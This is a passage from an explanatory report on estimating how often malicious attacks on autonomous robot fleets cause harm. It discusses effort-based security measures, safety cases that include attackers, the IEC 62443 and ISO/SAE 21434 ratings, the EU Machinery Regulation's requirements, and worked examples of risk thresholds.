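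The robots' software also changes. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that operating evidence supports a reliability claim only if it comes from the same version of the software. The paper is concerned with faults, and applying its rule to attacks creates a conflict between fixing security flaws and gathering evidence. A company that releases a security update every month never accumulates much exposure for any version, while one that stops updating gets a long record for a robot with known flaws.

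When a system's version or environment changes, Zhao and colleagues use a joint prior for the rates of failure from faults before and after the change. A company that has removed a flaw and changed nothing else may reasonably believe the new version is no worse. That belief is harder to justify for the attack rate, because attackers can learn a new method or lose interest for reasons unrelated to the update.

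### Counting effort instead of time

In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) proposed measuring security the way engineers measure reliability. Security ratings at the time described a system's safeguards, not how often anyone got past them. Engineers often measure failures over time, but a system that nobody attacks can run forever without a breach. The paper therefore suggested replacing time with the attacker's effort, which could include hours, money and skill.

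The attack rate can be calculated as the number of breaches per hour of effort multiplied by the hours of effort per year. Suppose tests show that a skilled intruder needs 200 hours on average to take over one of a company's 1,000 robots, and that intruders spend 100 hours a year on the fleet. The expected number of takeovers is 0.5 a year, or 0.0005 per robot-year. If a new AI tool cuts the work to 40 hours, the rate rises to 0.0025 per robot-year even if intruders spend no more time. The company can hire testers to measure how long a takeover takes, but it would have to guess how many hours intruders spend each year.

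Littlewood and colleagues raised many doubts about their own proposal:

- Attackers probably try their best ideas first, so the chance of success per hour falls as they continue. But they also learn about the system, which raises it. The two effects might cancel out, but only data could show whether they do.
- A failed attempt can be worth something. Someone who has ruled out half the possible passwords could sell that knowledge to another attacker.
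- After the first breach, the same flaw may allow many more with little effort.
- Some breaches are never seen by the system's owner.

To account for unseen breaches, they proposed comparing the owner's view with that of an all-knowing observer during a security test. If the owner saw only a few of the breaches in the test, he should treat his view of the system in ordinary use as too optimistic as well. In the terms used here, the test would estimate *d*. They also proposed experiments in which recruited attackers would try to break into a system. *On measurement of operational security*, by Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues, briefly describes a pilot to find out whether researchers could collect the necessary data.

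The approach suits frequent attacks best. Littlewood and colleagues recommended starting with modestly secure systems, because only those would be breached often enough to study. The egging of robotaxis would be frequent enough, unlike the takeover of an entire humanoid fleet.

### Safety cases that include an attacker

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A security-informed safety case also examines how an attacker could invalidate each step of the argument. This can expose problems that an analysis of faults would miss.

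Suppose one of the company's robots has two separate braking systems, each with a 0.001 chance of failing in a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.000001. Now suppose an intruder has a 0.0001 chance per year of getting into the update server and changing the software of both. The chance of losing both brakes rises to about 0.0001, a hundred times the original figure. The evidence about each brake is still correct, but the failures are no longer independent.

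*The Missing Layer in Robot Safety Assurance* (2026), a sponsored article by VicOne in The Robot Report, points out that a robot can follow an attacker's commands while every component works as designed. A test that looks only for broken parts would find nothing wrong with such a robot. VicOne sells tools for testing and monitoring robots, but the argument doesn't depend on its products.

The main advantage of a safety case is that it can make the attack rate matter less. A mechanical limit on speed or force that software can't change would protect people from intruders as well as bugs. If it cut the share of attacks that cause harm from 2% to 0.1%, attacks would add only 0.000015 harms per robot-year, even at the upper limit of 0.015 attacks per robot-year. The company would no longer need a good estimate of the attack rate to show that faults cause more harm than attacks.

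A safety case can also obscure the fact that the attack rate is unknown. A statement such as "only authorised staff can use the update server" may look like evidence, but it is an assumption that nobody will steal a password. Salako and Muhammad mention Assurance 2.0, an approach to safety arguments that calls for explicitly addressing "defeaters", the doubts that would undermine a claim. Listing a stolen password as a defeater at least shows where the argument depends on that assumption.

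### Declining to give a probability

Some engineers think that no one should put a probability on a malicious attack. The introduction to CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft European standard on protecting machines against tampering, states that the probability of someone maliciously using a vulnerability "cannot be predicted". It adds that risk can be assessed only through the effect on functional safety, meaning the control functions that keep the machine safe.

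There are good reasons for this view. Attackers can respond to a defence, as in the two-depot example. A figure such as 0.015 attacks per robot-year looks like a measurement even when most of it comes from a guess about visibility. A manufacturer under pressure to ship could also choose a value of *d* that makes its robot look safe.

But engineers still have to judge how likely an attack is, even without giving a numerical probability. *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, an article by IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software, describes how the draft grades threats. Engineers consider how exposed a machine is, how capable an attacker might be and how much time the attacker would have. From this they derive a safety-related security level for each safety function, from 0 for completely isolated networks to 3, which IBF Solutions associates with a "highly probable or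 almost guaranteed attack".

The draft also states that vulnerabilities can't create new hazards. This is true in a narrow sense, because an arm that can crush a hand can do so whether a fault or an intruder moves it. But an intruder can deliberately cause a combination of failures, such as the loss of both brakes, that engineers may have dismissed as too unlikely to matter.

Declining to give a probability makes sense as a warning against false precision, but less so as a way to make decisions. The company can avoid false precision by asking whether the attack rate could plausibly exceed a certain value, which takes less knowledge than predicting the rate.

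### Ratings for attacks on cars and factories

Under ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, engineers trace each path an attacker could take and rate its feasibility as high, medium, low or very low. One common method bases the rating on how long the attack would take, how much expertise and inside knowledge it needs, what equipment it needs and how much opportunity the attacker would have. Easier attacks get higher ratings. Engineers then combine the rating with the severity of the consequences to get a risk value.

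Putting a traffic cone on a robotaxi would get a high feasibility rating, because anyone can do it in seconds. The rating would be the same in San Francisco during a protest campaign and in a suburb where nobody has bothered a robotaxi. Feasibility is closer to *s*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, than to *a*, the number of attempts. It can also rise suddenly if someone publishes a method that previously took an expert months to develop.

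IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, sets security levels according to the kind of attacker a system should resist. Engineers divide a plant into zones with similar security needs and choose a target level for each.

| Level | What the zone should resist |
|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental violations |
| 2 | Deliberate attacks with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
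| 3 | Sophisticated attacks with moderate resources and motivation, and knowledge of industrial systems |
| 4 | Sophisticated attacks with extensive resources, the same specialised knowledge and high motivation |

They compare the target with what the equipment can achieve and what the installed system does achieve. Like the design basis threat in nuclear security, a level describes which attackers a system should resist, but not how many to expect.

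These ratings can still narrow an estimate. If the company's robots met only level 1, it would be a mistake to use a success rate from well-protected equipment. But neither standard supports converting "medium" into 0.1 or level 3 into 0.001.

### What the EU requires from January 2027

The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for workplace safety. It makes resistance to some attacks a condition of selling a machine. Under Annex III of the European Union's regulation, manufacturers must design machinery so that

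- connecting another device, directly or remotely, doesn't lead to a hazardous situation
- safety-critical software and data have adequate protection against accidental or intentional corruption
- the machine collects evidence of legitimate and illegitimate changes to its software or settings
- its control system withstands, where the risks call for it, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard.

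The Regulation doesn't set an acceptable attack rate. Deciding what is "reasonably foreseeable" requires judging what attackers are likely to do, but after the Ecovacs takeovers it would be hard to call an intruder's use of a robot's remote controls unforeseeable.

The record-keeping rules could eventually make attacks more visible, but they don't give outside researchers a way to count them. Machines must be able to keep a log of interventions and safety software versions for five years after each upload. Machines that can change their own behaviour and work with some autonomy must also keep data on the decisions of their software-based safety systems for one year. Both requirements exist only so that manufacturers can demonstrate compliance when a national authority asks.

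The CENELEC draft is meant to show manufacturers how to meet these requirements, using its own method or parts of IEC 62443. According to IBF Solutions, it had reached its final vote by October 2026, so its wording may have changed since the December 2025 version.

In January 2026 manufacturers urged the European Commission, in CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), to postpone the cybersecurity requirements to December 2027. This would align them with the Cyber Resilience Act and give smaller firms time to recruit or train experts. In August EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) still gave 20 January 2027 as the date the Regulation starts to apply. It also reported that the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI in machinery by 2 August 2028. A company planning its safety estimate now can therefore expect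 the rules for AI-controlled robots to change again.

### From a range to a decision

The company should report harm from faults and harm from attacks separately, because they require different remedies and the evidence for them differs greatly in quality. A single total of 0.0004 would hide that three quarters of it comes from attacks nobody has seen. The company should also list fleet-wide attacks on a separate line.

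| Source of harm | Harms per robot-year | What the figure rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Faults | 0.0001 | Component tests and design checks |
| Separate attacks | Upper limit between 0.00003 and 0.0003 | Two years without a confirmed attack, and *d* between 0.1 and 1 |
| Fleet-wide attack | Upper limit of about 0.016 | Two fleet-years, assuming the company would notice |

The last figure is the yearly probability of 0.78 multiplied by the 2% chance of harm. It is far too high to be a useful forecast, but leaving it out would imply that two years of operation had shown fleet-wide attacks to be rare.

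The company should then vary one assumption at a time to see which matters most. For separate attacks with visibility *d* at 0.3, the upper limit on harm is 0.0001. Replacing the flat prior with the Jeffreys prior lowers it to 0.000064. Halving or doubling the 2% gives 0.00005 or 0.0002, and setting *d* to 0.1 or 1 gives 0.0003 or 0.00003. Visibility therefore has the largest effect within that row, but the assumption that robots fail separately matters far more to the estimate as a whole.

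The next step is to find the attack rate at which the decision would change. Suppose the company would withdraw the robots if total harm exceeded 0.0002 per robot-year. Faults account for 0.0001, leaving 0.0001 for attacks. If each attack has a 2% chance of causing harm, the critical rate is 0.0001 ÷ 0.02 = 0.005 attacks per robot-year, or five takeovers a year in the fleet. Managers and security staff may find it easier to judge whether they could be missing five takeovers a year than to estimate the rate with no starting figure.

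If *d* is above 0.3, the upper limit for separate attacks is below 0.005, and those attacks give the company no reason to take the robots out of service. The company could test whether *d* is above 0.3 by having authorised testers stage 50 harmless takeovers without warning the staff who monitor the fleet. If the staff recognised at least 21, the company could conclude with 95% confidence that they recognise more than 30% of such attacks. The result would apply only to the methods the testers used, and staff who suspected a test might be unusually alert.

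A similar test would take too long for fleet-wide attacks. If there were no separate attacks, the critical yearly probability would be 0.005, or one fleet-wide attack in 200 years, and the company would need about 600 years without one to establish that the risk was lower. It would do better to divide the robots into ten groups with separate keys and servers, so that an attack that would have reached all 1,000 might reach only 100. The critical probability would then rise to 0.05 per year, provided the groups didn't share the same flaw and the attacker couldn't repeat the attack on the other nine.
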